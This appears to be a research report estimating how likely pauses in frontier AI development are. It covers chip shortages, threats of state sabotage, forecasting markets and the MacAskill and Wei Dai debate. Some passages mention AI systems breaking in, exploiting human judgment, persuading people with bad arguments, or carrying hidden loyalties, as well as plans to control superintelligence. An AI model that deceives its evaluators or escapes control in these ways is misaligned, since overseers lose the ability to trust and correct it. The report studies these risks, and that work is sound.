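The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including those designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon. It has begun production in Arizona, but most of its leading factories and packaging plants are in Taiwan. A war or blockade could stop new supplies within weeks. If companies had to build new factories, replacing those supplies would take four to five years.

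The last row of the table covers this case, in which the stock of chips stays fixed. Data centres would keep running and algorithms would keep improving, but new experiments would contribute less and less. Whitfill and colleagues estimate recent algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year. If their equation holds and doubling the experiments doubles the pace of discovery, progress would fall to 2.2-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. The time horizon would only double over those three years, compared with about 35-fold growth on the old trend of a doubling every seven months.

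The leading developers could soften the effect of a long cut-off by buying other companies' chips. Raising their share of the world's computing power from 20% to 80% would give OpenAI and Anthropic another fourfold increase, about a year of normal growth. Automated research could also help. Even so, a long cut-off is the most likely of these shocks to slow the entire frontier severely for years.

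It would still not be a long frontier-wide pause, because no developer would have to stop training, and a war would give governments reasons to get more out of the chips they had. They might take over data centres for military work. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of the largest American site. But China makes some of its own chips, so American developers would lose part of their advantage when they could least tolerate it. Safety researchers would get several more years, but the American and Chinese governments would probably no longer be talking to each other.

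### Sabotage and the threat of it

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states might hold one another back by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* explains, a state that builds superintelligence either keeps control of it and can overpower its rivals, or loses control and endangers everyone. Rivals suffer either way, so they would threaten cyberattacks or other sabotage against any such project, and the threat might be enough to prevent it.

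The first payoff table shows why this could work. A earned 8 by racing against a rival that paused, and only 5 by pausing as well. Suppose B could respond to racing with sabotage that cost A the whole market of 10 units. A would then do better to pause if it thought the sabotage had more than a 30% chance of succeeding. Even an uncertain threat can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game where both sides can stop.

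The threat must be believable, though, and critics doubt that it would be. *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* objects that the threats never settle into an equilibrium, and that uncertainty about them makes a fatal miscalculation more likely. Nuclear deterrence rests on an attack that everyone would notice, whereas a project to build superintelligence could look like ordinary commercial work until very late. A state that struck too early would have started a conflict over an ordinary commercial product. Sabotage may also achieve little. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, and Iran replaced them within months. A developer with copies of its model in several countries might recover faster.

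Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. If that is right, governments will be tempted to sabotage each other's projects whether or not anyone approves of the doctrine, and the practical task is to make such sabotage less dangerous. The reply is persuasive about motives, but it doesn't show that threats of sabotage would work. No government is publicly known to have attacked a rival's frontier training, even though American officials describe the AI race as a contest for supremacy.

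An actual attack would probably delay one project by weeks or months. The victim would become more secretive, spread its work over more sites, and be less patient with safety checks while it caught up. Successful deterrence, by contrast, could keep every major power below some level of capability for years. It is the only mechanism here that could produce a long frontier-wide pause in work above that level. Companies would continue ordinary frontier work below it, and safety researchers would have until the end of the stand-off to make progress.

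Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence needs "the right set of stabilizing measures". If those measures include an agreement on which projects are off limits, the pause would be coordinated, and only a stand-off that arose from unspoken threats would make an uncoordinated pause more likely.

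## What forecasters, markets and scenario exercises have said

Forecasters have estimated the probability of AI pauses since 2023. Most of their questions are about whether a single company will stop for any length of time. The few about a halt across companies or countries assume it would come from an agreement, so the forecasts mostly measure the chance of coordination.

### The question on large training runs

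The most direct question is Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024), which opened on 1 March 2024. It asked whether at least one of the three companies would announce before 2026 that it was pausing "all training runs above a certain size" for safety reasons. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' probability estimates into a community prediction and scores the users once the answer is known. A pause of any length counted, according to the criteria in Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training*, a play-money market tied to the same question.

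| Date | Community prediction | Forecasters | Equivalent chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 5% | 82 | About 4% |
| January 2025 | 4% | 81 | About 4% |
| June 2025 | 2.5% | 85 | About 5% |
| October 2025 | 0.1% | 129 | Under 1% |
| November 2025 | 0.1% | 133 | Under 1% |

The last column adjusts for the time left by converting each prediction to an annual probability. In mid-June 2025 the question had 6.5 months to run, so 2.5% is equivalent to 1 − 0.975^(12/6.5), or 4.6% a year. The Metaculus prediction halved between October 2024 and June 2025, but only because the deadline was getting closer. Forecasters had hardly changed their minds about the companies. By October 2025 they thought a pause was much less likely, even allowing for the shorter time left.

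Forecasters also disagreed among themselves. In January 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus was a 4.0% chance of a pause and the mean was 6.7%, so a minority thought a pause much more likely than the rest did. Around the end of 2024, traders on Manifold put the chance at 12%, while Metaculus users put it near 5%.

The deadline passed without such an announcement. Less than eight months later, on 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced its two-week halt in reinforcement learning.

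None of the 2026 pauses would clearly have met the wording. OpenAI's September halt comes closest. It covered training of the company's most capable models, which are probably also its largest, but OpenAI defined the halt by capability and never mentioned size. In August OpenAI held back its largest planned run while smaller training continued, which fits if one run can count as "all" the runs above some size. Anthropic's postponed pre-training run fits only on the same generous reading. Anthropic's suspension of some training environments doesn't fit, and neither does OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which concerned a release.

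The same company actions in 2026 can raise or lower a forecaster's estimate, depending on whether they count as such a pause. A forecaster might have begun 2024 thinking it equally likely that the yearly chance of a pause was 4% or 30%. If 2024 and 2025 count as years without a pause and 2026 as a year with one, the 30% figure becomes four times as likely as the 4% figure. If 2026 counts as a third year without one, the 4% figure becomes about two and a half times as likely as the 30% figure.

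The forecasters of 2025 weren't wrong, since the event didn't happen in their 22-month window. A reader could easily have taken their low forecast as a general prediction about whether AI companies pause, but a forecast for 2024 and 2025 was never much evidence about 2026 because the technology was changing so fast. The 2026 pauses followed break-ins by models far more capable than any that existed when the question opened.

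### Dangerous capabilities and joint statements

An older Metaculus question, *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023), concerned pauses before 2025 by companies that had detected dangerous capabilities. It drew 52 forecasters and resolved No for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in January 2025. It had no size condition, so OpenAI's August 2026 pause in work on Astra would have fitted it better than it fits the question about large training runs. A strict judge might still have objected that OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, which is weaker than detecting them.

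A question about coordination, Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), asked whether the companies would commit before 2026 to constraining their AI's capabilities. The forecast was 10% in June 2025 and 0.5% that November, when 59 people had made predictions. The question resolved as No.

In June 2025, forecasters thought a joint statement by three companies was four times as likely as a pause in large training runs by even one. That was a natural guess, because a company gives up less by signing a statement than by pausing. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work without waiting for anyone else, while the White House accord, the nearest thing to a joint statement, set no limit on capabilities. A company can benefit from making repairs whatever its rivals do, but it benefits from a promise to limit capabilities only if they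 keep it too.

In Metaculus' *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?*, 15 forecasters also estimated that artificial general intelligence would arrive in May 2030 with such a statement and in April 2028 without one. The 25-month difference doesn't measure the statement's effect, because companies would be more likely to sign one if progress were already proving difficult, which would itself delay its arrival. Metaculus annulled the May 2030 forecast because the companies never made the statement, so nobody can check its accuracy.

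Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027?*, which is still open, concerns specific limits on how independently a company's AI can act. The prediction fell from 22% in October 2025, with 47 forecasters, to 10% in July 2026, with 96. Given the time left at each date, both figures come to roughly 20% a year, so the shorter time remaining can explain the fall.

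### Betting on a pause before 2027

Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet real money on events, offers a contract with much broader terms. Under the *AIPAUSE* rules, the contract pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind has "paused development or training on any model", or any other AI research, for safety reasons. The rules set no minimum size or length.

ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026) traded at 10% on 3 June 2026. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* showed 13% the same month. Eleven weeks after 3 June, OpenAI announced a pause that meets the terms on any ordinary reading. The listing requires The New York Times to verify the outcome, so a pause that the newspaper did not report might not count.

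A single surprise doesn't prove that the 10% price was wrong, but the price carried very little information. Traders had put about $5,000 into the contract over its whole life, and $4 in the day before ClearMarket recorded the price. By contrast, they had bet nearly $67 million on the Texas Senate race by late October, according to The Straits Times' *Prediction markets face US midterms test as election bets soar* (2026). The article cites academic studies, including one of nearly 2,500 markets on the 2024 election, that generally find prediction markets well calibrated, meaning that events priced at 10% happen about 10% of the time. It also cites research by a Washington non-profit that found relatively small bets can move political markets. A market with $5,000 in it is much easier to move than an election market.

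Wording can also decide who gets paid. *It's Not on the House*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes a dispute over whether the rapper Cardi B "performed" at the 2026 Super Bowl, where she danced and mouthed lyrics without a microphone. Traders had put more than $47 million into Kalshi's market on the halftime show and over $10 million into a similar one at its rival Polymarket, and the exchanges settled the two markets differently. A market on an AI pause could lead to a similar dispute, because "pause" is at least as ambiguous as "perform".

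A Manifold market on AI has the same problem. *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* stood at 25% in May 2026, with three traders. It counts delayed releases as well as halted training, but only at companies with a market capitalisation above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion. OpenAI's August halt might not count, because a private company has no market capitalisation in the usual sense. Anthropic's delay should count, because Anthropic had sold shares to the public 11 days before announcing the delay.

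By autumn, traders considered a pause much more likely. On 10 October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) relayed a Polymarket post with those odds. A three-week bet on one company pausing now cost 40 cents on the dollar, whereas in June a seven-month bet on any of four companies pausing had cost 10. OpenAI had restarted its training on 1 October but did not disclose this until the 23rd, so some traders may have thought it was still stopped. Anthropic announced a delay on 30 November, a month after the bet had ended.

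The post was also an advertisement for Polymarket. The New York Times has found hundreds of false and misleading posts on the company's social media accounts, according to a Wikipedia entry that the Swedish news site Omni quoted in *Kristersson har gått om Andersson hos Polymarket*. The 40% figure is good evidence that traders had come to consider a pause possible, but not that its probability was close to 40%.

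### Whether a warning shot would lead to a halt

Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (2026) is one of the few forecasts that go beyond a single company. Alexander, a blogger who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates a 50% chance of a warning shot before the "point of no return", after which humans could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. By a warning shot he means an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people about AI as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 frightened them about terrorism. He sees a 40% chance that the United States and China agree on a well-designed pause before the point of no return. If the United States decided today that it wanted such a pause and approached China, he thinks the talks would have a 15% chance of success.

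Alexander doesn't estimate how likely a pause would be after a warning shot, but his other figures imply a chance between 40% and 80%, assuming warning shots make a pause more likely. The chance would be 40%, the same as his overall figure, if a warning shot made no difference, and 80% if a pause could happen only after a warning shot.

That seems high. A disaster has to pass several tests before it leads to a halt:

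- **People must connect it with AI.** Scientists still disagree about where covid came from, and it would be harder still to show that a chatbot had helped someone to design a virus.
- **They must want less AI as a result.** After a pandemic they would want AI to help develop vaccines, and after a cyberattack they would want it to find the remaining security flaws.
- **It must come as a shock.** If attacks get worse a little at a time, the public may get used to them.
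- **There must be time to act, and a plan ready.** Covid killed at least 15 million people, and governments have still done little to prevent the next pandemic.

A cyberattack by an AI system might not lead to a pause, even if it caused widespread alarm. In 2021 hackers attacked the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline, and fuel ran short across the south-eastern United States. a similar attack by an AI system would alarm people at least as much. But when Anthropic caught hackers using its Claude model in 2025, it argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defence. A government convinced by this argument would respond to an attack by buying more AI.

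These tests apply to a political response, which would usually mean coordination. A developer can respond to an incident that falls well short of them. OpenAI did not need a public outcry to stop some of its work in the summer of 2026, because it could see that its own models had done the damage. But for every developer to stop without an agreement, each would have to conclude from an incident that its own models had the same fault, and the fault would have to take at least six months to repair. An incident that alarming would also be the most likely to make governments intervene.

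Alexander's 40% covers a long period, since his most likely scenario puts the point of no return around the late 2030s or early 2040s. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about 3.4% a year. Manifold traders in February 2025 gave a 5% chance that an international pause on large training runs would be in effect on 1 January 2028. At Alexander's rate, the chance of an agreement by then would have been about 9%, and some agreements would have lapsed before that date. The two forecasts are therefore closer than they look. Alexander mainly has in mind an agreed limit on the speed of training, so his pause would often be a coordinated slowdown.

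### Workshops, scenarios and games

In the spring of 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop for about 20 professional forecasters and AI experts. Participants worked with four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how fast AI advanced and how far companies and countries cooperated. They then forecast the effects of various policies. An average of only five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience", meaning that new information or more discussion could easily change them.

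One scenario, "Pause Perdures", describes how a long pause might come about. OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025. The next year, terrorists use a similar model to hack politicians' email and cameras in five countries and blackmail them with real and fake material. Resignations, suicides and an assassination follow. When Interpol discovers the cause, the United States leads the world towards a treaty banning training runs above about 10²⁸ operations. China resists at first, then joins because the treaty gives it access to AI chips.

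The story was almost exactly right about the timing of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It was much less accurate about the conditions that made the treaty possible. In the scenario, China is at least five years behind, and only three companies and the US government can train a model as good as GPT-5. In 2026, Chinese developers were actually about six or seven months behind American ones, and several Chinese companies were near the frontier. Even experts who set out to imagine a lasting pause included a treaty, a shocking crime and a China that was years behind in AI.

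The participants also expected the number of developers to grow. They gave a 68% chance that more than ten would be at the forefront by 2030, or 51% if policies restricted hardware. A developer counted as at the forefront if its training run used at least a tenth of the computing power used to train the first transformative AI, so the list could include some companies well behind the leader. Even so, a pause by all of them would be harder to arrange than one by the few companies in the story, and harder still without a treaty.

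The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international halt, also describes four possible futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). In one, countries build the means to stop AI development and eventually use them. In another, the US government races to develop advanced AI itself. In the third, today's light regulation continues, though MIRI doubts that it could last. In the fourth, countries slow each other's AI development by threatening sabotage.

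Only the fourth scenario includes a lasting slowdown without an agreement. It requires projects to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing their models, but not so secure that rival governments can't see what they are doing or interfere. MIRI rates the risk of war in this scenario as high. It has no scenario in which competing companies decide to stop for a long time. MIRI campaigns for a halt, so it might be expected to stress that one won't happen by itself, but it had no obvious reason to leave out the possibility of sabotage and did include it.

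Researchers also run tabletop exercises, in which players take the parts of company heads, presidents and sometimes the AI systems. These games can reveal moves that nobody had considered and show what players want to know before they agree to slow down, such as whether a rival has a secret model. But they are a poor way to measure how often real leaders would stop. The designers decide how dangerous the AI is and how much a pause would hurt each player, the players don't risk losing real money or office, and many of them already worry about AI. The samples are also small. If players slowed down in 6 of 20 perfectly realistic games, the true rate could easily be anything from 12% to 54%. Players also talk to each other during the game, so most of their pauses would count as coordinated.

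### Adding up the routes

None of these forecasts gives the default probability of a long frontier-wide pause, but a rough estimate is possible from the separate ways one could happen. If there are several routes to a pause, it fails to happen only if every route fails. For independent routes with probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*:

P(pause) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*)

The table applies this to pauses that start between 2027 and the end of 2029, assuming no deliberate coordination. The entries for single routes are illustrative guesses informed by the earlier evidence.

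| Route | At least one developer, two weeks or more | At least one developer, six months or more | Every frontier developer, six months or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs after an incident | 90% | 5% | 0.1% |
| A developer's own judgment of the danger | 40% | 8% | 0.2% |
| Shared alarm and tacit restraint | 15% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Government action with another aim | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Shortage, crash or war | 15% | 8% | 0.2% |
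| Threats of sabotage | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| **Any route, if independent** | **96%** | **24%** | **1.6%** |
| **Any route, if they overlap completely** | **90%** | **8%** | **0.5%** |

In the first column, the chance that every route fails is 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.98, or 4%, so the chance of a pause is 96%. In the last column, the probabilities are so small that adding them gives almost the same answer as the formula.

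Repairs are by far the most likely cause of a short pause, as they were in 2026, but they rarely take six months and almost never stop every company. A crash could bankrupt one developer but would not stop the rest. The probability for threats of sabotage falls least from the second column to the third, because a stand-off between governments would restrain all the leading countries at once.

The routes share causes, so they aren't independent. A single break-in could force one company to make repairs, persuade another that its models are too dangerous, and make each expect the other to hold back. Alexander notes that longer timelines and more warning shots both make pauses more likely, and each would affect several routes. Because the routes tend to succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is lower than the formula gives. It can't be lower than the chance of the most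 likely route, and the table's bottom row uses that minimum.

Shared causes raise the chance that all developers stop. Suppose six frontier developers each have a 5% chance of a long stop. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one stops is 26%, and the chance that all six do is about one in 64 million. Now suppose that in 4% of futures, researchers discover a danger that affects every model and that nobody knows how to fix. In those futures, each developer has an 80% chance of stopping. In the others, each has a chance of a little under 2%, so the average is still 5%.

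The chance that at least one developer stops falls to 14%, because many of the stops now happen together. The chance that all six stop rises to about 1%, and almost all of that comes from futures in which the discovery occurs. A forecaster who multiplies the developers' separate chances will therefore greatly underestimate the chance of a frontier-wide pause. That chance depends mostly on how likely a discovery that would convince everyone is, and no past case helps much in estimating this.

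That 1% includes some coordinated pauses. Suppose governments or companies agree on a halt in half of the futures with the discovery. Excluding those leaves 98% of all futures, and 2% of all futures have the discovery but no agreement. Among the remaining futures, the probability that the discovery occurs and all six developers stop is 0.02 × 0.8⁶ / 0.98, or about 0.5%, which is the table's figure for shared alarm.

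The figures in the last column are much less certain than their decimals imply. Raising the entry for shared alarm from 0.5% to 3% would raise the total to about 4%, and nobody has data that could rule out the higher figure. The first column is more certain because companies have already paused for weeks several times. Slowdowns need a separate estimate. The row for shortages, crashes and war is small here, but it would probably be the largest in a table of slowdowns.

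## How the probability bears on the choice between pausing and relying on later AI

People who worry about AI can put their effort into campaigning for a pause, or they can assume that none will come and prepare for fast development, perhaps with help from the AI systems it produces. That choice depends on how likely a pause is, but also on how long it would last, when it would come and how much a campaign could change the odds.

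### The exchange between MacAskill and Wei Dai

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) argued that effective altruism, the movement he helped found, should take on many more of the problems that AI brings. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and those who work on AI have concentrated on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. MacAskill wanted more of them to study whether AI systems have interests, how AI might mislead the public, and how a small group might use it to seize power.

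Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for his early work on digital money, replied that humanity probably can't solve all of these problems without a pause lasting decades. Deciding how to treat AI systems may require an understanding of consciousness, which philosophers have sought for centuries. Protecting people from AI persuasion may require a theory of what makes philosophical reasoning good or bad, and related fields have moved slowly. Wei Dai would also use the pause to enhance human intelligence, so that each new generation could work on the problems faster than the last. He feared that a movement built around these problems would attract people whose careers depended on having answers, which would make them slow to admit that they needed more time.

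MacAskill answered that he too favoured slowing down, especially pausing once AI reaches human level. But he asked why Wei Dai wanted to solve the problems completely when people could aim to improve the odds. They could train AI systems to work on these questions months earlier than companies otherwise would, make sure leaders listened to the results, and check models for hidden loyalties that might help someone stage a coup.

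Another commenter tried to find out where the two really disagreed, and asked MacAskill whether he held any of these views:

- Even aligned AI might corrupt human values, and a sane world would pause for decades. But no pause is on offer, so people should make AI better at philosophy and hope that this is enough.
- Aligned AI would not corrupt human values, and a fairly simple arrangement, such as giving everyone a share of the universe and letting them trade, would lead to a future close to the best possible.
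- Humans should hand the big questions to AI altogether. AI trained to match the best human philosophers would handle new questions as well as they do, and much faster.

These were the commenter's guesses, so they are not evidence of what MacAskill believes. The commenter agreed with Wei Dai that a pause would be best, and listed points that might decide the argument, including how likely a pause is by default and how much difference a campaign could make.

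The strongest case for handing questions to AI compares it with the people who would otherwise decide. Few presidents or chief executives are good philosophers, and they would be deciding in a hurry. Wei Dai objects that nobody could tell whether the AI was doing well, because only human judgment can currently assess progress in philosophy, and it may be easier for an AI system to exploit that judgment than to make real progress. Different systems might also give different leaders different answers, and Dai raises the example of what Grok tells Elon Musk about philosophy.

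The commenter also asked Wei Dai what he would want from AI if there were no pause. Wei Dai ranked strategy above philosophy, because a system that gave trustworthy strategic advice could help people decide what else to ask it.

AI companies already depend on later AI for a narrower purpose. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* (Wilbin, 2026), an 80,000 Hours interview, describes them all as planning to use AI to help make AI safe. In another interview, from June 2026, the founder of the research non-profit Resolution told Reed that the companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. Researchers can test whether a model follows instructions but have no comparable test for whether its theory of consciousness is true, so relying on AI for Wei Dai's problems requires more trust than relying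 on it for alignment.

### Dickens's comparison of four approaches

Michael Dickens (2025), in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, looked at the same choice a month later. Post-alignment problems are those that could still ruin the future after someone had solved alignment, including misuse, the treatment of AI systems, mass unemployment and moral error. Dickens doesn't expect ordinary research to solve them within ten years, because similar philosophical questions have seen very little progress in 300. He considers four other approaches:

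1. Look for research that would help with all the problems at once.
2. Pause frontier development until people know how to solve them.
3. Develop human-level AI, use it to work on the problems, and probably pause before superintelligence.
4. Steer development so that a superintelligence is more likely to solve them itself.

He thinks looking for better research topics has quickly diminishing value, since people eventually have to choose a plan. In one way, he finds a pause more attractive for post-alignment problems than for alignment, because companies are working on alignment but almost ignoring the other problems. In another way, he finds it less attractive, because most people don't care about the welfare of AI systems or wild animals, so they might waste the extra time, and an aligned superintelligence might do better.

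Dickens has several doubts about steering a superintelligence towards philosophy. Trainers can't reliably reward good philosophy, because experts can rank Kant above an undergraduate but may not be able to rank him against Hume. Companies might also have to change their training methods a great deal. And a system that found the right answer would still have to act on it. Dickens notes that factory farming continues even though most moral philosophers agree that it is wrong.

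In March 2026 the commenter calebp replied that if humans can solve these problems, human-level AI can too. He argued that a superintelligence would almost by definition be better at philosophy than people are now, even if philosophy was its weakest subject. He also thought that a pause at human level would reduce the risk from misaligned AI more than Dickens thought, because people have much better evidence that they can control human-level AI than that they can control superintelligence.

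He is probably right about what AI will eventually be able to do, but Dickens worries mainly about the order of events. If AI becomes good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy, there may be an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, before anyone has solved the philosophical problems. AI that could in principle solve them would then arrive too late, unless developers stopped to give it time.

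Dickens concludes that pausing is the best answer, though he doubts that it is achievable and isn't certain it would help. One reader, who works on the risk that AI will increase inequality, also wanted a global pause but had "no idea what I personally can do to help achieve that". The reader did know of some useful things to do about inequality, which is a good reason for one person to choose that narrower problem even if a pause would do more good overall.

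### What the probability of a pause changes

The commenter probably used "the default likelihood of a pause" to mean the chance of a pause without any extra effort. That includes a pause arranged by governments, whereas this report's default probability excludes deliberate coordination. Someone choosing what to work on needs the wider figure, called the starting probability here. The earlier estimate of the default probability of a long frontier-wide pause was about 1% by the end of 2029, so any higher starting probability must come mostly from coordination.

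The starting probability affects the expected value of work that is useful only if no pause comes, such as preparing AI systems to give advice during an intelligence explosion. At a starting probability of 2%, this work has 98% of the value it would have if a pause were impossible, and at 20% it has 80%. This tenfold difference in probability therefore lowers the work's expected value by less than a fifth.

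The value of advocacy depends on how much a campaign changes the probability of a pause. One way to model this change is with log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If a campaign adds 0.5 to the log-odds, it multiplies the odds by about 1.65, whatever they were before.

| Starting probability | After a push of 0.5 | Gain in percentage points |
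|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.3% | 1.3 |
| 20% | 29% | 9 |
| 50% | 62% | 12 |
| 80% | 87% | 7 |

The same push therefore adds about seven times as much to the probability of a pause when it starts at 20% as when it starts at 2%. It adds less at 80% than at 20%, because a pause is already likely. If a campaign raised the probability from 80% to 87% and a pause then happened, there would be a 92% chance that it would have happened anyway (assuming the campaign could not have prevented one), so the campaigners would deserve little credit. If the same push had started at 20%, that chance would be 69%.

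An agreement likewise adds less if a pause is likely without coordination. Suppose a campaign makes an agreement 5 percentage points more likely, and a long pause follows an agreement half the time. If the default probability is 1%, the campaign raises the overall chance of a long pause by about 2.5 points. If the default probability is 20%, it raises the chance by only 1.5 points, because some of the agreements would replace pauses that would have happened anyway. A low default probability is therefore a reason to value an agreement more, provided campaigners can get one.

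A campaign may not have the same effect on the log-odds at 2% as at 20%. If a pause is unlikely because governments have considered it and firmly refused, a campaign may hardly move them. But the first serious attempt could have a large effect if a pause is unlikely because nobody has seriously asked, as Grace suspects. The starting probability is the same in both cases, so a campaigner can't use it to work out which one applies.

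In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in February 2026, MacAskill said that the pause advocacy he had seen seemed counterproductive. He would prefer that the US government require each frontier developer to write down how its AI should behave and to provide good evidence that the model complies and has no hidden aims. He thinks measures like this are cheap and "much, much more likely to happen" than an international pause.

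Dickens expects a pause to be hard to achieve, but easier than solving every post-alignment problem without one. MacAskill considers what an extra hour of work or dollar of funding would achieve, while Dickens compares how realistic the complete solutions are. Both could be right, because a full solution may require a pause even if the next hour or dollar does more good elsewhere.

### Why length matters

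MacAskill and Wei Dai also disagree about how much a short pause is worth. MacAskill thinks each doubling of the time available for an intelligence explosion adds at most as much value as the one before. Extending it from six months to a year would then be worth at least as much as extending it from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier to achieve. He points out that research usually has diminishing returns, and that even a little extra time would stop people from being taken by surprise.

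Wei Dai replied that several problems may have to go right together. He suggested comparing the chance of solving one problem with the chance of solving four. If the chance of solving one problem after a pause of *x* years is

f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

then the chance of solving four independent problems, each with the same odds, is f(x)⁴.

| Length of pause | One problem solved | All four solved |
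|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| Six months | 52% | 7% |
| Ten years | 75% | 32% |
| Twenty years | 88% | 59% |
| Thirty years | 94% | 77% |

With one problem, the second decade adds only half as much as the first. With four problems, the second decade adds slightly more than the first (27 percentage points against 25), because solving the last problem helps most when the others are already likely to be solved. The third decade adds less.

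The formula is an illustration, and its result is sensitive to the number of problems. With three problems instead of four, the second decade already adds less than the first. The problems also may not be independent, since a better understanding of consciousness or good reasoning might help with several at once. A future with one problem unsolved might also keep much of its value. All of these possibilities favour shorter pauses. But Wei Dai expects human enhancement to speed up research late in a long pause, and thinks people might at some point become wise enough to make good decisions about AI, which would make the last few years especially valuable.

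Toby Ord gave a similar example in a comment on MacAskill's essay. Suppose there is a 90% chance that misaligned AI takes over and, if it doesn't, a 90% chance that people waste most of the future's value anyway. The chance of a near-best future is then 1%. Completely solving either problem would raise it to 10%, but halving both risks would raise it to about 30%. MacAskill replied with a less extreme case, with a 90% risk of takeover and a 50% loss of value from everything else. Solving the takeover problem then does a little better than halving both (50% against 41%), though he thought halving both would probably be easier. A pause would help by giving people time to work on every problem at once.

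A rough calculation can combine the length of a pause with its probability. Suppose success means solving all four of Wei Dai's problems, and a campaign adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a pause. The alternative is research that adds one percentage point to the chance of success, but only if there is no pause. The table shows the gain in the overall chance of success, in percentage points.

| Option | Starting probability 2% | Starting probability 20% |
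|---|---|---|
| Campaign for a six-month pause | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Campaign for a ten-year pause | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Campaign for a twenty-year pause | 0.7 | 4.8 |
| Research for a world without a pause | 0.98 | 0.8 |

If the starting probability of a pause is 2%, the research does about three times as much good as a campaign for a ten-year pause. The two do equal good at about 6%, and at 20% the campaign does about three times as much as the research. So the commenter was right that the probability could settle the argument, but mainly because it is assumed to affect how much a campaign can achieve. If the same campaign could add 5 percentage points from any starting probability, it would do more good than the research even at 2%.

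A campaign for a six-month pause does much worse than the alternative in both columns, because six months is worth less than one percentage point under Wei Dai's formula. Under MacAskill's rule, however, lengthening a six-month intelligence explosion by six months could be worth nearly a quarter as much as lengthening it by ten years. A reader who accepts that rule should care a great deal about well-timed short pauses.

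On either view, the pauses that are most likely without coordination have little value. When one company stops for two weeks to make repairs, its rivals carry on, so the world gains almost no time to think about consciousness or the concentration of power. The high probability of such pauses is therefore not a reason to do less work on these problems.

### Pausing now or once AI can help

In a separate discussion with Wei Dai, another participant suggested that a pause might be ten times as useful if it came when AI was capable enough to help with the problems. He argued that people have a limited willingness to pause and should save it for the best moment. A pause that achieved nothing visible might make another one less likely. He thought pausing just after the release of GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful.

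Wei Dai asked why there could be only one pause. An early pause could set a precedent and create institutions for a later one. Researchers could also use it to make AI better at philosophy and long-term strategy. Otherwise, he warned, developers might pause later with systems that speed up programming and persuasion far more than the subjects that matter most. Training works best with plenty of data and quick feedback, which philosophy lacks. Persuasive systems could even slow philosophy down by convincing people of bad arguments.

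The other participant expected AI to speed up philosophy more than natural science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. Wei Dai has accepted that this is plausible. This speedup would give a late pause a large advantage if AI could reason well about philosophy, and none otherwise.

Forgoing an early pause to preserve the willingness to pause later makes sense only if a later pause is reasonably likely. In an example with invented numbers, an early pause has a value of 1 and a late pause has a value of 10. If the late pause has a 5% chance of happening, its expected value is 0.5, so an early pause would be worth taking even if it ruled out the late one. If the late pause has a 30% chance, its expected value is 3, and an early pause would do net harm if it reduced that chance by more than 10 percentage points.

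MacAskill has a different reason for waiting. He told 80,000 Hours that the size and speed of an intelligence explosion depend on how much computing power exists when AI begins to automate AI research. Companies could keep accumulating chips during a pause in training. If the world's computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be about six times greater after a two-year pause. MacAskill would therefore prefer faster progress in algorithms now, so that automation begins with fewer chips and the explosion is slower. He sees more promise in limiting the supply of chips, though countries might still build factories and power stations that could quickly make up the shortfall.

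However, a later pause may be harder to get. Companies fall further behind by stopping when AI is already speeding up their research, and governments may by then see each month as decisive. Clearer evidence of danger would make a pause easier to get. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, and that matters more to the decision than how useful AI assistants would be during the pause.

The chance of a pause also matters to people who intend to rely on human-level AI. Dickens points out this plan usually requires a pause too, since someone must stop development after AI becomes useful for philosophy and before an intelligence explosion. Without a pause, people would have to solve all the problems in the time between AI greatly increasing productivity and AI gaining control of the future. He thinks that would work only if the problems were much easier than they look.

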